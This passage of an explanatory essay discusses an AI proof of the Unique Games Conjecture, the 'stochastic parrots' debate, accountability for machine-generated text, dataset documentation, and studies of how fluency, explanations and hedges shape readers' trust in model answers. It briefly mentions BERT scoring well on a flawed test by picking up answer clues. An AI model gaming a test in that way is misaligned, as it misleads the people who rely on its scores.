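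In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also published a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

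BERT could do well on a flawed test by picking up clues to the answers, but that cannot explain this result, because nobody had already found an answer. "Haphazardly" is also an unfair description of how the system worked. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten possible moves at each, a system that chose at random would have one chance in 10^100 of producing it.

Whether the system understood what it proved is a separate question. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as *B* follows from *A* and "*A* implies *B*". A program can check such a list without knowing what the symbols mean. Mathematics is therefore the subject in which skill with form can achieve the most, and Bender could accept the proof and still deny that the system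 understands it.

But if a system can settle a famous conjecture by manipulating form alone, we learn little about what it can do from calling it a manipulator of form. The 2021 argument was partly a warning about research strategy, because Bender and colleagues suspected that bigger models were leading the field "down the garden path". That was wrong as a forecast of what the technology could achieve. However, the 2026 systems relied on much more than next-word training, so their success doesn't prove that size alone was enough.

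Mathematicians who use these models still check the output. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find mistakes and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. Lean removes much of this work, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended conjecture.

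### Who answers for generated text?

Three problems would remain even if language models understood every word they process, because these problems concern the text that developers collect and the duties of companies. The Othello experiment and the 2026 proofs therefore don't affect them. First, the word filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English. Second, a model trained on old newspapers would learn old attitudes, just as a person who read nothing else might. Third, a reader harmed by a false answer would need to know who was responsible for it.

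Bender and colleagues illustrate the problem of accountability with a mistranslation. In 2017 a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated this into fluent Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him before anyone had checked the translation. A human translator could have answered questions about the phrase and would have had a reputation to lose.

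The paper says that synthetic text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it". That is too strong as a legal claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Bender's later wording is better. In the 2026 encyclopedia entry, she writes that automation makes accountability "harder to trace (though no less present)". She draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who gave four reasons for this: many people contribute to a system, software licences deny liability, users accept bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the computer. All four could apply to Mr Hale's summary. The model's developer, the company that sold the software, the care service and the social worker could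 each blame somebody else or the machine. The service could avoid this by making a named person check each summary against the note before anyone uses it.

Gebru has applied the same argument to recent warnings about AI. In October 2026 the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) published an interview with her under a headline to the effect that companies must not use "runaway models" as an excuse to escape responsibility. A month later, in Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she argued that executives who predict either utopia or apocalypse are really asking for control of the technology. Their motives are hard to establish, and the danger could be real even if the warnings serve the companies' interests. But her point about responsibility holds either way, because companies still choose whether to release a model they cannot control.

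### Should developers collect only what they can document?

The paper mainly recommended budgeting for documentation when creating any dataset, and collecting only as much text as that budget could cover. Otherwise developers build up "documentation debt", where a dataset is undocumented and has become too large to document afterwards.

Developers did not accept the limit. In a 2022 talk, Bender answered "No" to whether the development of large models had slowed, and "Yes, but…" to whether documentation had become more mainstream. Since then, the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, has published Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, with an account of its sources and filters. A very large corpus can therefore be open to inspection, and many companies that describe their training text only vaguely do so by choice, not because the text is too big to document.

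Whether the limit makes sense depends on what "documented" means. If it means that someone has to read every page, no corpus large enough to train a modern assistant would qualify. Michael Lissack, quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Navigating the High Seas of AI*, complained that the paper lists harms "as if benefits did not matter". His complaint is unfair to the paper's discussion of automatic captions for Deaf people, but a strict limit would have meant giving up many benefits of larger models.

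Size is much less of an obstacle if developers only need to describe the corpus as a whole. If they examine 1,000 pages at random and find that 10% are in a particular dialect, the true share is very probably between 8% and 12%, whether the corpus has a million pages or a trillion. They can also sample the pages that a filter removes, which would have revealed the problem with the blocked-word list before anyone trained a model on the filtered text.

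Sampling is much less useful for rare material, which can matter a great deal. Brunet and colleagues reversed an embedding's association between men and science by removing 0.07% of the newspaper articles it was trained on. About half of all random samples of 1,000 articles would contain none of the removed ones. To find them, the researchers needed the full text and a method for tracing a particular bias back to its sources. Even a thorough written description would not have been enough, so developers should also let outside researchers search the text itself.

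## Why do readers believe fluent answers?

Most readers will never search the model's training data, and many won't open the document an answer summarises, so they judge the answer mainly by how it reads. According to Bender and colleagues, readers supply much of the coherence they find in machine text. People also tend to believe statements they can take in easily, an effect psychologists have studied.

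### Does easy reading make a statement seem true?

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people process text. Natural, well-formed text is usually easy to process, but other features, such as the colour of the letters, also affect this.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 students to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in yellow, green or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. But the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, so the two sets of judgements overlapped almost completely.

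Even that estimate may be too high. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of colour contrast in two online experiments, although people read the high-contrast statements faster.

The effect of repetition is much better established. People rate a statement they have encountered before as truer than a new one, whether or not it is true. Dechêne and colleagues combined 70 studies in 2010 and estimated the effect at 0.49 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process.

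A well-written paragraph is different from a bright colour or a repeated sentence, so these experiments only hint at how people read machine text. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, the repetition effect appears reliably only when people see easy and difficult statements together. Someone who reads only polished chatbot answers may therefore get little extra confidence from the polish, but one polished summary among hastily typed care notes could seem unusually trustworthy.

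Relying on ease to judge truth can be reasonable. Reviewers of a 2026 meta-analysis pointed out, in its published *Peer Review File*, that ease often goes with better signs of truth, such as agreement with what a person already knows. But people don't notice where the ease came from. A clear, well-organised care record used to suggest that somebody had written it carefully, but a language model can write just as clearly about a hip operation that isn't in the source note.

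### How do readers react to a misleading translation?

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) had participants read five translated news passages and rate their trust in the machine translation system that had supposedly produced them. After rating each passage, participants saw a human translation of it. The fourth translation was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong in meaning for a third. The other four translations were good and the same for everyone.

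The analysis covered 89 people. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered with the next good one. After the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good one. Seeing the human version didn't make people trust the misleading translation less. Their average trust in it was 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

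This was a pilot with one example of each error. Only 28 people saw the misleading translation, so the result is consistent with a true fall of up to about 0.8 points. Martindale and Carpuat didn't check whether participants understood the human version, so some may not have noticed that it contradicted what they had just read. The reaction to the clumsy translation was reasonable, since half of the otherwise careful readers misunderstood it.

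The Facebook mistranslation shows what can happen when nobody compares a translation with the original. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, reports that the man had posted a photo of himself smiling beside a bulldozer with a cup of coffee. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the police thought the photo fit the words "attack them". The Arabic phrases for "good morning to you all" and "hurt them" differ by one letter, but the Hebrew translation did not show this similarity. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police discovered the mistake only when they questioned the man.

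A second translation from the same software would have made things worse, because it translated the phrase into English as "hurt them". A commenter on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) noticed that Facebook had put a link under the translation inviting readers to rate it, but the people who most need a translation can't rate it.

### Can readers tell when a model is likely to be wrong?

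*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants did not see.

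In the table, a higher AUROC means confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), and a lower ECE means better calibration.

| Answers from | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
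| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of these questions right, compared with 85% of a broader sample, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. The choice of questions wouldn't explain the low AUROC, which measures how well readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

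Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging which answers were correct. Readers trusted explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words more than those of 24 to 34 words, and had the least confidence in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". AUROC, which measures how well readers' confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, where 0.5 is chance.

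An answer's length can also change for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Sadi and colleagues put medical questions to five open models, sometimes adding that the user was a patient, a physician or a researcher. Stating any of these roles made the answers about 45% longer. If readers take length as a sign of knowledge, people who state their role may find the answers more convincing.

The last column of the table shows what could happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" when its confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this rather than testing a live system. They gave people explanations with different levels of certainty, then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on those ratings, which makes the result look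 better. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and ECE was 0.203, still better than with ordinary explanations.

Better-matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. A warning is of little use to someone who doesn't know the answer and can't look it up. Across those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

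### What does "I'm not sure, but" change?

*I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but". The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

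| Help | Same answer as the AI (%) | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 |

The personal hedge significantly improved accuracy. The impersonal hedge led to a smaller gain, which could be due to chance. People were also more likely to search the internet themselves when an answer began with a personal hedge (34.1% of the time, compared with 23.0%).

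Participants without the AI did best, but only because the AI was wrong so often. When it was right, people who saw its unhedged answers got 88.5% of the questions right, compared with 77.9% for those without it. When it was wrong, they got 33.0% right, compared with 64.7%. If people behaved the same way with a better system, it would start to help once it was right about three-quarters of the time.

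Hedging can make readers less accurate when the AI's answer is correct. In the group that saw personal hedges, a hedge lowered readers' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. For impersonal hedges, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and rose from 32.8% to 48.0% when it was wrong. Judging by these rough, exploratory figures, even personal hedges would do more harm than good if placed at random in a system that was right more than about three-quarters of the time.

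A model needs to hedge the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Models rarely hedge their wrong answers, but the answers they do hedge are wrong more often. In Sadi and colleagues' test, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Readers should take a hedge seriously without treating its absence as a sign that the answer is right.

How much readers rely on an answer also depends on the exact words that introduce it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". Few writers would expect such a large difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", so developers need to test the phrases their models use on readers.

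Personal hedges also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their average willingness rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Impersonal hedges caused no such drop, so a company that wants people to keep using its assistant has a reason to choose impersonal hedges, even though they helped people less.

Steyvers et al. and Kim et al. showed people answers from 2023 and 2024 systems. Today's assistants are right more often, so trusting them is safer on average, but readers still need a way to tell which answers to check.

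### What can a reader check in a single answer?

A reader who has the source can check faithfulness from a single answer. A manager who opens Mr Hale's note will see that it doesn't mention a hip operation. Without the note, the manager can't check, just like the officers who couldn't read Arabic.

The 95% under the summary is harder to check, because even an accurate figure would allow one summary in 20 to contain an error. But a manager who checked 20 summaries marked 95% could spot a large gap between that figure and the true accuracy. If the figure were accurate, the chance of finding errors in four or more of the 20 would be less than 2%. At the invented service's true accuracy of 70%, about six would contain errors. Smaller gaps take far more checks to detect, around 200 to tell 95% from 90% reliably.

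Bias is the hardest of the three to notice, because Mrs Hale's summary reads well on its own. A manager who compared it with her note would see that the model left out her difficulty with bathing and stairs, but not that it included this difficulty when the same note described a man. Managers normally read about one person at a time, so they have no reason to run the note again with the sex changed.

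### What helps readers, and what does it cost?

Links to sources help only people who open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked at least one link in about a third of cases, but in about two-thirds they said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. Some may have counted reading the titles, and one participant accepted an answer if a link's title agreed with it. Because all the AI answers had links, the experiment can't show whether links improved accuracy, but they didn't stop people from following most of the AI's wrong answers. A long list of unopened links, like the 19 that Perplexity attached to its answer about the Myanmar earthquake, can make an answer seem better supported than it is.

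Opening links takes time, and so does comparing a source with the summary, as Seo and colleagues found when they checked statements by hand. Martindale and Carpuat's result also suggests that readers may overlook a contradiction even when they can see both versions.

A program could make the comparison easier by placing each claim next to the source sentence that supports it. "Has fallen twice" would appear beside "He fell twice in March", and "hip operation" beside a blank. But the program would sometimes hide an invention by matching it to the wrong sentence, or make the reader doubt a true claim by leaving a blank beside it. The layout also wouldn't help someone who can't read the source language.

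Readers can save time by checking only the claims that would change what they do. A manager with one free carer doesn't need to verify that Mr Hale is 81, but should look up the hip operation and the trouble with stairs in both notes, because those could decide whom the carer visits.
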